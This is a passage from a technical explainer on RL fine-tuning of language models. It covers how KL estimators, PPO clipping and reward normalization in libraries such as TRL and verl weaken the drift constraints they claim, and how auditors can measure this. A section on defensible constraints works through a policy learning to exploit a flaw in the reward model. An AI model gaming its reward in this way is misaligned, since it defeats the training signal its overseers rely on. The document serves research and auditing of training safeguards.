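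A token-by-token penalty in the loss keeps only the term with s = t. So even k2, which has the right gradient for each next-token distribution, gives only part of the gradient for the whole response.

Suppose both models are equally likely to choose A or B as the first token. After A, their next-token distributions differ by 0.226 nats, and after B they agree. The true gradient for the first token's log-odds is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.226 = 0.057, which makes A less likely because it leads to divergence. The token-by-token gradient is zero because the models agree on the first token.

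The mismatch is harder to describe when k3 is in the loss. Its gradient averages over the reference model's next tokens, but the text preceding those tokens was written by the policy. Tang and Munos point out that this gradient is not part of the gradient of any established divergence between whole responses.

Researchers disagree about whether the missing terms are desirable in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores them. Zhang and Ba accept the mathematics but recommend the token-by-token penalty for reasoning models. They argue that when responses are long and rewards are reliable, penalizing a token for divergence at later tokens has no benefit. Their method also replaces the frozen reference with a running average of the policy's past parameters. This average follows the policy, so the penalty slows drift from the original model but doesn't limit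 the total drift.

### Experiments that measure the divergence

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a choice among 100 options, with four samples per update. They started the policy far from the reference and gave it no reward. With k1 in the loss, the divergence rose over time, probably because the noise made the parameters drift randomly. With k3 in the loss, the divergence fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, the policy trained with k3 in the loss reached the optimum for KL(π_ref‖π) instead of the optimum for the stated objective.

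They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave about the same reward for a given KL divergence, while k1 in the loss gave the least. The likely explanation for the match is that the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of the divergence nearly coincide. In the two-token example, a policy of (0.61, 0.39) has a true gradient of 0.00996, and k3 in the loss gives 0.01000. (In the reward, k3 gives −0.00004 there, so it provides practically no constraint even before it starts to do harm.)

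The gradients did produce different results when the models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by minimizing KL(π‖π_ref), with the larger model as π_ref. Using k3 in the loss reduced the divergence very little. The correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and whole-response gradients reduced it faster still. This is the most direct evidence about enforcement because the chart plots the same KL divergence that appears in the formula. However, it comes from imitation, and Tang and Munos only speculate that long reinforcement learning runs would behave similarly.

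### "A Comedy of Estimators"

In December 2025, Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They studied k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, but not k2.

They started with a toy model that writes sequences of zeros and ones, where the chance of a one depends on how many ones came before. The exact gradient has a formula in this model, so they could measure the bias directly, over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each. Only k1 in the reward had a low bias. k3 in the reward had the highest, and k1 in the loss had a high bias but relatively low variance.

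They next trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The current policy generated all the samples. Each response's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other four responses to the same problem, with no division by a standard deviation. A separate set of runs used asynchronous training.

| Configuration | Average gradient with fresh samples | Training with fresh samples | Asynchronous training |
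|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several β | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Unstable |
| k3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable | Stable |

If k1 in the loss adds nothing on average, runs that use it should resemble runs without a penalty. The stable runs did, but the others failed, possibly because β multiplies the noise. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1, but the paper is inconsistent about β = 0.1, which a figure caption lists as unstable and the text as stable.

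Shah and colleagues tested the two stable configurations after 250 steps on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. At β = 0.05, Qwen with k1 in the reward scored 6.21% higher on mathematics and 19.06% higher on science than Qwen with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). All four figures are relative improvements, averaged over the tests.

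A further test at β = 0.1 used each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing term. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone. k3 in both places had the best science scores, although k3 in the reward alone had wrecked training. Since the estimator was the same, this is good evidence that the gradient caused the trouble.

The scores are weaker evidence about the constraint, because they measure ability at mathematics and science, not closeness to the reference model. Raising β lowered the scores for both stable configurations, so a penalty that constrains less at the same β could score higher for that reason alone. On a code-reasoning task, the run with no KL penalty did best. A fair test of enforcement would compare the configurations at equal KL divergence, as Tang and Munos did. Shah and colleagues found that KL(π_ref‖π) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as expected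 from the mathematics, but they say this does not explain the difference in performance.

The asynchronous runs used Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (roughly, the number of updates by which the sampling policy may lag), and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a level of 10. Although no configuration has an unbiased gradient with stale samples, adding k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty, and k1 in the reward again had the better final scores. A penalty can therefore stabilize training even if it does not enforce the formula in the paper.

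Shah and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward as the default and list the settings that select it:

| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

These settings are not safe with every algorithm. Yao and colleagues put the KL penalty in the reward under standard GRPO, which normalizes the sum of reward and penalty within each group. Training collapsed for all three of their Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters), but succeeded when the penalty was in the loss. Part of that normalization is dividing by the group's standard deviation, which Shah and colleagues did not do in their main runs or in their Countdown runs, which used Dr. GRPO. Their recommendation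 therefore holds for the algorithms they tested, but training may collapse for a GRPO user who copies only the KL settings.

Yao and colleagues instead normalize the task reward first. Then, for each token, they subtract β times the sum of k1 from that token to the end of the response. This keeps the whole-response gradient out of the normalization. Their largest model solved 96.1% of 500 MATH problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 90.2% when the penalty was in the loss. But the 4-billion-parameter model did worse with the new method on two sets of competition problems.

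### Samples from an older policy

After the first gradient step on a batch, the samples come from an older policy, π_old. Zhang and colleagues observe that GRPO corrects for this in the reward part of its objective, by multiplying it by the probability ratio ω = π/π_old, but not in the KL part. They multiply the KL estimator k3 by the same ratio.

The size of the error depends on how far the policy has moved since sampling. Suppose π_old was (0.8, 0.2) and the current policy is (0.9, 0.1), a large change for one batch. The true gradient is still 0.161. Without the weight, k2 in the loss gives 0.282 and k3 in the loss gives 0.567. k1 in the loss now averages −0.100 instead of zero, because lowering the log probability of tokens that π_old sampled pushes the policy away from π_old. This may help explain why Shah and colleagues found k1 in the loss less stable when they took several steps per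 batch.

The ratio also repairs the gradient on fresh samples, which is surprising because its value there is exactly 1. Its gradient is not zero, however. By the product rule,

$$\nabla_\theta(\omega\,k3)=\omega\,\big[k3+(1-r)\big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi=\omega\,k1\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi,$$

since k3 = r − 1 − log r. The ratio brings back the score-function term that automatic differentiation had dropped. What remains is the gradient of k1 in the reward for a single token, sample by sample. The low variance of k3 therefore improves the logged value but not the gradient.

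The correction fixes the gradient only if automatic differentiation includes the weight, which the printed formula does not show. Programmers often mark such weights as constants. If they do so here, the average value of the penalty is still correct for stale samples, but its gradient goes back to 0.300 in the two-token example. Zhang and Ba make the dependence explicit by writing the ratio as π divided by a constant copy of itself.

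### Which fixes developers adopted

*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the weighted k3 and gives stability as the reason. When the policy makes a token much less likely than the reference does, r is huge, and ordinary k3 in the loss pushes that token's probability up with an unbounded weight. The resulting noisy updates accumulate and degrade the samples. The weighted version removes this problem because ω·k1 goes to zero as the policy's probability for the token does.

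The report calls the corrected gradient unbiased, which is true for the next-token divergence. But the correction omits a token's effect on later divergence, and the preceding text still comes from the older policy. DeepSeek's developers also vary the penalty's strength by domain, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. A single β would therefore not describe the constraint on the finished model.

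Hugging Face's TRL library makes the correction optional. TRL's *Paper Index* includes a recipe for reproducing *DeepSeek-V3.2* that sets `use_bias_correction_kl=True`. The recipe takes its β of 0.001 from the earlier DeepSeek-R1 paper because the V3.2 report does not give one. An auditor of any other TRL run should check whether the option is set and not assume that an up-to-date library applies the correction.

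The verl library offers a different fix, described in its documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. Adding a plus sign to an estimator's name, as in `k3+`, keeps the estimator's value but uses the gradient of k2. This gives the correct token-level gradient on fresh samples, but the plus sign does not itself add the ratio needed for stale ones.

The same page lists `kl`, meaning k1, as a permitted type of KL loss. In verl, `kl` is the recommended setting for a penalty in the reward, but it has no effect on average when the penalty is in the loss. The KL loss is off by default, and according to the page, GRPO users should turn it on. A user who enables neither the KL loss nor the reward penalty has no KL penalty, whatever coefficient the configuration file contains.

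*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses k2 to train models that write by filling in masked tokens in any order. It cites Tang and Munos to support the claim that k2 gives the correct gradient. On Sudoku puzzles, training was steady with k2 in the loss and collapsed midway with k1, while the model barely learned with k3. The k3 result is weak evidence about ordinary GRPO, because Ou and colleagues apply the formula to the whole response, where r can become enormous.

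### Whether k3 in the loss is a defensible constraint

k3 in the loss has a reasonable defense. It trained stably in every setting that Shah and colleagues reported, it pulls the policy toward the reference, and near the reference it closely matches the stated penalty. A team could simply state that it penalizes the next-token KL(π_ref‖π), averaged over texts the policy writes, and the code would then enforce the statement on fresh samples.

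Whether the substitute is acceptable depends on what the constraint is for, because the two penalties tolerate different kinds of drift. Tang and Munos give the optimal policy under KL(π_ref‖π) as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{c-r(x,y)},$$

where r(x, y) is the reward and c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under the stated penalty, the optimum is proportional to π_ref·exp(r(x, y)/β).

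In one example, the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The lower-reward response has a probability of 0.003% at the stated optimum, compared with 3.8% under the substitute, KL(π_ref‖π). The substitute better preserves the original model's behavior, which suits a team that wants to retain general abilities or variety.

Now suppose that one response exploits a flaw in the reward, and the reference model gives it a probability of one in a million. It earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. At the stated optimum, the policy produces the exploit 2.2% of the time. With KL(π_ref‖π) as the penalty instead, it does so 90% of the time. This penalty averages over responses that the reference model would write, so it stays small when the policy adopts a new behavior, as long as the old ones keep a modest share of the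 probability.

The same asymmetry appears in the weights on individual tokens. If the policy makes a token 10,000 times more likely than the reference does, the correct weight against that token is 9.2, and it grows as the policy drifts further. The weight from k3 in the loss is 0.9999 and can never exceed 1.

The exploit calculation treats a whole response as a single choice and assumes that training reaches the optimum. In practice, a policy may never sample a one-in-a-million response and so never be rewarded for it. But the KL penalty was introduced partly to keep the policy where the reward model is valid, and k3 in the loss is a weaker safeguard for this than the formula it usually accompanies. A team that relies on k3 should at least monitor k1 on fresh samples, since KL(π‖π_ref) rises sharply when a rare behavior becomes common, even if the penalty does little to prevent it.

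## Clipping and the unwritten parts of PPO

Many training runs combine the KL penalty with PPO's clip, which developers use to keep each update small. When β is zero, the clip is the only limit left in the objective. It removes the incentive to move the probability ratio further once the ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, but it doesn't bound the ratio or the KL divergence. Some papers nevertheless describe the range as a bound on the ratio.

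### From a theorem to a clipped ratio

The clip is the last in a series of approximations that began with a theorem. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that

$$\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi)-C\,\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\,\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here η(π) is the new policy's expected total reward, and L(π) is an estimate of it based on the situations the old policy reached. For a language model, a situation s is the text so far. A is the advantage, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The two sides are equal when π = π_old, so any update that raises the right-hand side must improve the policy.

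The penalty in this theorem is too strong to use. With γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, C is 39,600, so a maximum divergence of 0.01 nats incurs a penalty of 396 units of reward. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the maximum divergence. That limit would have to hold in every situation, so they replaced the maximum with the average over the situations that the old policy visited. They call this second replacement a "heuristic approximation". The resulting algorithm, TRPO, estimates the average from samples and uses a quadratic approximation to the KL divergence. In their experiments, limiting the average worked about as well as limiting the maximum.

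As a safety constraint, however, a limit on the average is much weaker than a limit on the maximum. If two policies agree after 999 texts and differ by 5 nats after one more, the average difference is 0.005 nats, which satisfies a limit of 0.01. The theorem also gives no guarantee for runs without discounting, because C is infinite at γ = 1, the default in Hugging Face's PPO trainer.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, then took the KL divergence out of the main objective, so that an ordinary gradient optimizer could do the work. With ω = π/π_old as the probability ratio, PPO maximizes

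$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\omega A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\omega,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\Big],$$

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest edge. They compared this objective with several alternatives on seven simulated robots, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, the best KL penalty scored 0.74, and training with neither scored −0.39. This was good evidence for clipping as a way to earn reward, but the comparison did not measure how far the policies moved.

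### What the clip does to one token

These are the cases at ε = 0.2:

| Advantage | Ratio ω | ωA | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Pushed up |
| +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Pushed up |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | Pushed down |
| −1 | 3.0 | −3.0 | −1.2 | −3.0 | Pushed down |

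With an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.5, the minimum is the constant 1.2, so the gradient is zero. A penalty on the distance would pull the ratio back, and pull harder as the ratio grew.

With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 3, the clip has no effect. The token has become three times as likely even though the update should have made it less likely, probably because updates for other tokens raised its probability. Leaving its gradient unclipped is correct because the gradient lowers that probability again. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed the minimum from PPO's objective so that the clip acted here too, and training failed on every robot task they used.

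When the advantage A is negative and the probability ratio ω is high, the weight on ∇log π is ωA, so a ratio of 100 produces an enormous update. TRL's recipe for the INTELLECT-2 model caps the ratio at 4 to make training more stable. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 5, the objective becomes the constant −4, and the token's gradient is zero. The cap limits the size of the update, but it also removes the gradient that would have lowered the ratio.

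Schulman and colleagues described the clip accurately in 2017, as removing the incentive to move the ratio outside the range. Later descriptions often turn this into a bound. The survey *RLHF* (2025) says that the clip function "constrains" the ratio to the range. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gets it right, stating that clipping is neither a hard trust region nor a safety guarantee. (A trust region is the neighborhood of the old policy in which its samples are still a reliable guide.)

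### Why the ratio and the KL divergence can keep growing

A clipped token contributes no gradient, but its probability can still change because the other tokens in the batch update the same parameters. Suppose "sure" has a ratio of 1.25 after one prompt, which is clipped, and 1.05 after a similar prompt, both with positive advantages. The second token still has a gradient, and the update that makes "sure" more likely after the second prompt probably does the same after the first. Momentum in the optimizer has a similar effect because it carries earlier gradients forward.

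Wang and colleagues proved the general version. If the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that moves a clipped ratio further outside the clipping range, any sufficiently small step along that gradient will do so. They checked a million samples and found this condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

At ε = 0.2, the nominal upper limit on the probability ratio is 1.2, but the largest measured ratio exceeded 4 on nearly every task. On three tasks, more than 30% of all ratios were out of range at the end of an update cycle. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) used a tighter clip of 0.1 and a learning rate that decayed to zero. On a simulated four-legged robot, the ratios still ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, and they spread further as the number of passes over each batch increased.

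Keeping the sampled ratios in range would not bound the KL divergence either. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.499999 and 0.000001, and the new policy swaps the last two. If the sampled token was the first, its ratio is exactly 1, but the divergence between the two policies is 6.56 nats in either direction. Wang and colleagues prove that with at least three options, KL(π_old‖π) can be infinite even when the sampled ratio stays in range. This matters for language models because most texts occur only once in a batch, so at each position the clip usually applies to only one token out of a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000.

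If the code did keep the ratio of every token in the vocabulary between 0.8 and 1.2, KL(π‖π_old) could be at most 0.020 nats per token. That still allows 20 nats over a 1,000-token response, twice the top of the range that Hugging Face's training FAQ recommends for the total distance from the reference model. The limit also applies to each batch separately, so at best clipping restricts how fast the policy can change. A token with a probability of one in a million could reach 50% in 72 batches without its ratio ever exceeding 1.2.

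Clipping has some effect. When Wang and colleagues widened the range to ε = 0.6 or removed the clip, the ratios and KL divergences became much larger, and training failed on all the robot tasks. They also tried to make clipping a real constraint by reversing the slope outside the range, so that the gradient pulled the ratio back. They proved that an infinitely strong pull would keep the optimal policy in range. Their final version applies the pull to the KL divergence instead. It averaged 4,085 points on the walking task Walker2d, compared with 3,276 for PPO, but did slightly worse on a swimming task.

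### When the clip does nothing

Since every ratio starts at 1 for a new batch, the gradient of the clipped objective at the first update is exactly A∇log π, whatever the value of ε. The clip therefore cannot limit the first update, however large the learning rate makes it. If the program makes only one update per batch, the clip never acts. (Small numerical differences between the sampling and training software can move the ratios slightly off 1.)

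Runs that make only one update per batch are common, and PPO's clip has no effect in them. Hugging Face's quick-start command for its PPO trainer is an example, because it makes one pass over one mini-batch. The trainer's default is four passes, so the clip can affect the last three updates. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), two training recipes split batches of 512 into mini-batches of 128, which gives four updates if each batch is used once. A third recipe uses 128 for both sizes and sets β, the KL penalty's coefficient, to zero. If it also uses each batch once, neither the clip nor a KL penalty limits the run, and how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the reward.

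*DeepTool* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, says that clipping bounds the ratio "to prevent excessive deviation from the reference policy", but the loss it prints contains no clip. The ratio in that loss divides the current policy by a constant copy of itself, so it always equals 1, and the table of settings gives β as 0.0. If the code matches the printed loss and settings, no term in the loss limits deviation from the reference policy. Even a working clip would compare the current policy with the one that generated the samples, not with the reference policy.

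### A clip value of 10

TRL's documentation includes a GRPO recipe with `epsilon=10.0`, fifty times the usual value, and correctly attributes it to DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an open reasoning model, gives a clip ratio of 10 for its first stage of reinforcement learning. It explains that a lower value can cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one may cause instability.

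The resulting clipping range is −9 to 11. A probability ratio can't be negative, so the lower bound never takes effect, and tokens with negative advantages are never clipped. Tokens with positive advantages lose their gradient only after becoming more than eleven times as likely.

It is not entirely clear which ratio the clipping value of 10 applies to. DeepSeek's printed objective uses the ratio for the whole response, but its explanation refers to tokens, and TRL's GRPO clips each token separately. In a 1,000-token response, a whole-response ratio of 11 corresponds to an average increase of only 0.24% per token, so 10 would be a fairly strict setting.

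Another problem with TRL's recipe is that the clip never takes effect. DeepSeek's developers generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches of 512, so the clip could act in 15 of the 16 updates. The recipe sets `steps_per_generation=16` and `gradient_accumulation_steps=128`, with four responses per step on one device. It therefore generates 64 responses at a time and combines eight of these groups into one update of 512. According to another part of the same page, samples become stale only if `steps_per_generation` exceeds `gradient_accumulation_steps` or the program reuses each batch. Neither is true here, so every ratio is 1 and the value of 10 makes no difference. Matching DeepSeek's schedule on one device would require `steps_per_generation=2048`.

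The recipe also copies DeepSeek's β of 0.001 but not its rule of replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The recipe's KL penalty is therefore a stricter constraint than the one it is meant to reproduce, because it keeps pulling the policy toward the original model, whereas DeepSeek's penalty never limits the total distance from that model.

### What PPO's code contained besides the clip

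If the clip does not bound the policy's movement, something else must have kept early PPO runs stable. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked for the answer in OpenAI's standard code. They found nine additions that the PPO paper did not mention or barely described. Some of them only make sense for robots and games, but others are still in use for language models:

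| Addition in OpenAI's code | Hugging Face's PPO trainer for language models |
|---|---|
| Clipping changes in the value function's predictions | On, with a range of 0.2 |
| Scaling rewards by a running standard deviation | A related option, off by default |
| Orthogonal starting weights, scaled by layer | Not needed, since training starts from an existing model |
| Lowering the learning rate during training | On, with a linear schedule |
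| Clipping rewards to a fixed range | No setting |
| Normalizing observations | Not applicable to text |
| Clipping observations | Not applicable to text |
| Hyperbolic tangent activations | Fixed by the existing model |
| Limiting the overall size of the gradient | On, with a limit of 1.0 instead of 0.5 |

Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 on/off combinations of the first four additions. They trained a simulated humanoid and a two-legged walker with five random seeds per combination, choosing the best learning rate each time. Reward scaling, the falling learning rate and the starting weights all had a significant effect, and the highest rewards required all three.

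They then tested PPO and TRPO with and without the additions, to separate the effect of the additions from that of the algorithm. Each figure below is the average reward over at least 80 trained agents. The last row is PPO without clipping, using the best set of additions they found.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
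| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions usually affected reward more than the choice of algorithm did. On Hopper, they raised PPO's reward by 17% and TRPO's by 21%, while the two algorithms differed by at most 5% when both had the additions or both lacked them. On Humanoid, however, TRPO beat PPO by 28% when both had the additions, so Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of algorithm had no significant effect once the additions were held fixed is too strong. Their report that removing the clip from PPO made little difference is fair for Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d removing it lowered the reward by 13%, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

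Engstrom and colleagues also measured the distance between successive policies, which matters more for enforcement. In well-tuned runs on Humanoid, PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit of 1.2, with or without the additions. Yet the average KL divergence stayed below 0.07, the limit that TRPO used on the same task. With the additions, the divergence peaked halfway through training and then fell, while without them it tended to rise. The clipped objective was the same in both cases, so it can't have caused the difference. They suggest that the trust region depends heavily on how the optimizer takes its steps.

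Their tables of settings support this explanation. The best learning rates for PPO without a clip were about five to eight times lower than those for standard PPO. This probably also explains the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, whose training failed without a clip, since they list a single learning rate for their experiments. A team can apparently train without clipping by taking smaller steps. An auditor who wants to know what limited the policy's movement during a run should therefore ask for the learning-rate schedule and the gradient limit as well as ε.

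All of this evidence comes from small networks controlling simulated robots, so the effects may differ in size for language models, but the general problem also occurs there. Hugging Face's earlier reproduction of OpenAI's language-model code depended on the exact formulation of Adam and on dividing the model's outputs by the temperature, neither of which appears in the PPO objective.

Hugging Face's current trainer follows a later list, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which covers summarizing Reddit posts. The documentation also recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any response that lacks an end-of-text token, so for those responses the r(x, y) in the formula is no longer the reward model's output. To validate the trainer, Hugging Face trained a model with a billion parameters. An AI judge preferred its summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0%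 for the model it started from. This is good evidence that the trainer improves summaries, but a run with a broken clip might have passed the same test.

### How newer recipes clip

Developers have since changed both the range and the quantity they clip. The most common change, "clip-higher", raises only the upper limit. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses 0.8 to 1.28 for one family of models and 0.8 to 1.2 for the others.

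Clip-higher addresses the way a ratio limit slows the growth of rare tokens. At a ratio of 1.2, a token with a probability of 50% can rise by ten percentage points, but one with a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues noted that such a limit can keep a policy stuck on poor choices if the best option starts out unlikely. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 lets rare tokens grow faster, whether they are useful or harmful. The token that needed 72 batches to go from one in a million to 50% would need about 53.

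TRL's documentation lists settings for several published methods:

| Method | Ratio that the code clips | Range | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Each token's | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0 |
| INTELLECT-2 | Each token's | 0.8 to 1.2, with a cap of 4 | 0.001 |
| GMPO | Each token's, before averaging over the response | 0.67 to 1.49 | 0 |
| GSPO | The geometric mean over the response | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | 0 |

GSPO's clipping range is hundreds of times narrower than DAPO's, but the two ranges limit different quantities. For a 1,000-token response, GSPO's range allows the probability of the whole response to change by a factor of 0.74 to 1.49. Because GSPO clips an average over tokens, one token can become far more likely without triggering the clip if others become slightly less likely. To interpret ε, readers of a report therefore need to know which quantity is clipped.

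When β is zero, three of these four methods have no term that refers to the original model. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing the clip as well.

### Measuring whether the clip binds

An audit can start by checking how many optimizer updates the code makes per batch. If it makes only one, the clip is inactive and the other measurements only confirm this.

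For runs with more updates, the log should record the *clip fraction* separately for each update. This is the share of tokens whose gradient the clip sets to zero. It should be zero at the first update and usually rises after that. Hugging Face's trainer logs an average, `policy/clipfrac_avg`, and describes it as how often the clip constrains updates, but a high value means that many ratios have already crossed the edge of the clip range. The share of ratios outside the range is a different number, because it also includes cases where the clip has no effect, such as a ratio of 3 with a negative advantage.

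The trainer logs the average ratio as `val/ratio`, but a value of 1 is no evidence that the new policy is close to the old one. For tokens sampled from the old policy, the expected ratio is always 1, for the same reason that r averages 1 in the KL estimators. If the old policy is (0.5, 0.5) and the new one is (0.9, 0.1), the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, which average to 1. The documentation is right that `val/ratio` should stay around 1, since a value far from 1 indicates a fault, but it is wrong to present `val/ratio` as a measure of how much the policy has changed.

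The average of |ω − 1| avoids this problem. It is 0.8 in the example, and it would be zero only if the two policies agreed. Sun and colleagues use it in place of the clip and stop updating on a batch once the average passes a threshold. Their method did better than PPO on many robot tasks. It is closer to a real limit than the clip, although the last pass before the check can still overshoot the threshold.

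The log should also include the largest and smallest ratios, since an average can hide a few extreme tokens. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists the maximum ratio among the first things to check when ratios spike in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only part of the network.

Training code normally computes the ratios for all these measurements just before each update, so the log never includes the effect of the last one. With one update per batch, the logged ratio is always 1, however far each update moves the policy. To measure the full change, the program has to score the same batch again after the final update. At that point it can also compute the exact next-token KL(π_old‖π) on a few dozen of the responses, which accounts for the tokens that were not sampled.

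A replay can then show whether the clip affected the run. The team saves a checkpoint and the next batch, then runs the updates twice with the same random seed, once with the declared ε and once with a huge value, such as the 10³² that Engstrom and colleagues used to disable clipping. If the final parameters are identical, the clip did nothing on that batch. If they differ, comparing the two copies' ratios and KL divergences shows how much movement the clip prevented.

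## Normalizing rewards and the real strength of a penalty

β weighs the KL penalty against the reward, so code that rescales the reward also changes the strength of the constraint, even though β stays the same. The *effective KL coefficient* is the weight that the penalty really has, in raw reward units, after all the scaling in the code.

Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 5, and the code divides them by 5 before subtracting a penalty with β = 0.05. The program then maximizes

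$$\frac{r}{5}-0.05\,\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{5}\,\big(r-0.25\,\mathrm{KL}\big).$$

The factor of 1/5 in front changes only the size of the updates, so the effective coefficient is 0.25, five times the stated one. If one response scores one raw unit higher than another, the optimal policy raises its probability relative to the other by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With a coefficient of 0.05 in raw units, the factor would be e²⁰, or about 485 million. The constraint is stricter than stated here, but if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, it would be five times weaker than stated.

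### Running scales, whitening and clipping

*Running reward scaling*, one of the additions that Engstrom and colleagues found in OpenAI's PPO code, divides rewards by a standard deviation that the program keeps updating. If the code subtracts the penalty after this scaling, the effective coefficient changes with the standard deviation. When the standard deviation falls from 5 to 2 during training, the effective coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.10, although the value in the configuration file is still 0.05. If the code subtracts the penalty before scaling, the effective coefficient stays at 0.05.

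*Whitening* subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, usually over a whole batch. Mroueh (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many PPO implementations whiten advantages to stabilize training. If the KL penalty is in the reward, whitening divides the reward and the penalty by the same number, so the effective coefficient doesn't change. If the penalty is in the loss, whitening rescales only the reward's part of the update, so the effective coefficient is β times the standard deviation of the advantages.

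*Reward clipping* replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Inside the range, the effective coefficient does not change. Above it, a better response gets no extra reward but is still penalized for drift, so the constraint is stricter than stated. If the code clips the total after subtracting the penalty, the constraint can instead be looser than stated, because further drift does not reduce the total once it reaches the lower limit. Clipping can also hide how serious a violation is. With a range of −5 to 5 and a task reward of at most 1, a penalty of 6 for a mild violation and one of 20 for a severe violation both produce a reward of −5.

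### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO computes a new scale for every prompt. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a prompt's group of responses. With the KL penalty in the loss, the update for that prompt follows

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}\,\nabla\log\pi\Big]-\beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi\big]-\beta\sigma\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

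The effective coefficient is therefore βσ, which Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive for large groups. For rewards of 0 and 1, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. These are the values for groups of 16:

| Right answers | σ | Effective coefficient | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242β | +3.87 | −0.26 |
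| 4 | 0.433 | 0.433β | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.500β | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.242 | 0.242β | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | Only the penalty acts | 0 | 0 |

With normalized rewards, the constraint is always weaker than its coefficient β would imply in groups with mixed results, and it is about half as strong on very hard or very easy prompts as on medium ones. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates that, when the penalty is strong, the optimal policy's divergence from the initial policy is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) with raw rewards and 1/(2β²) with normalized ones, where p is the fraction of answers that are right. Normalization therefore multiplies the divergence by 4 when half the answers are right and by about 17 when one in 16 is.

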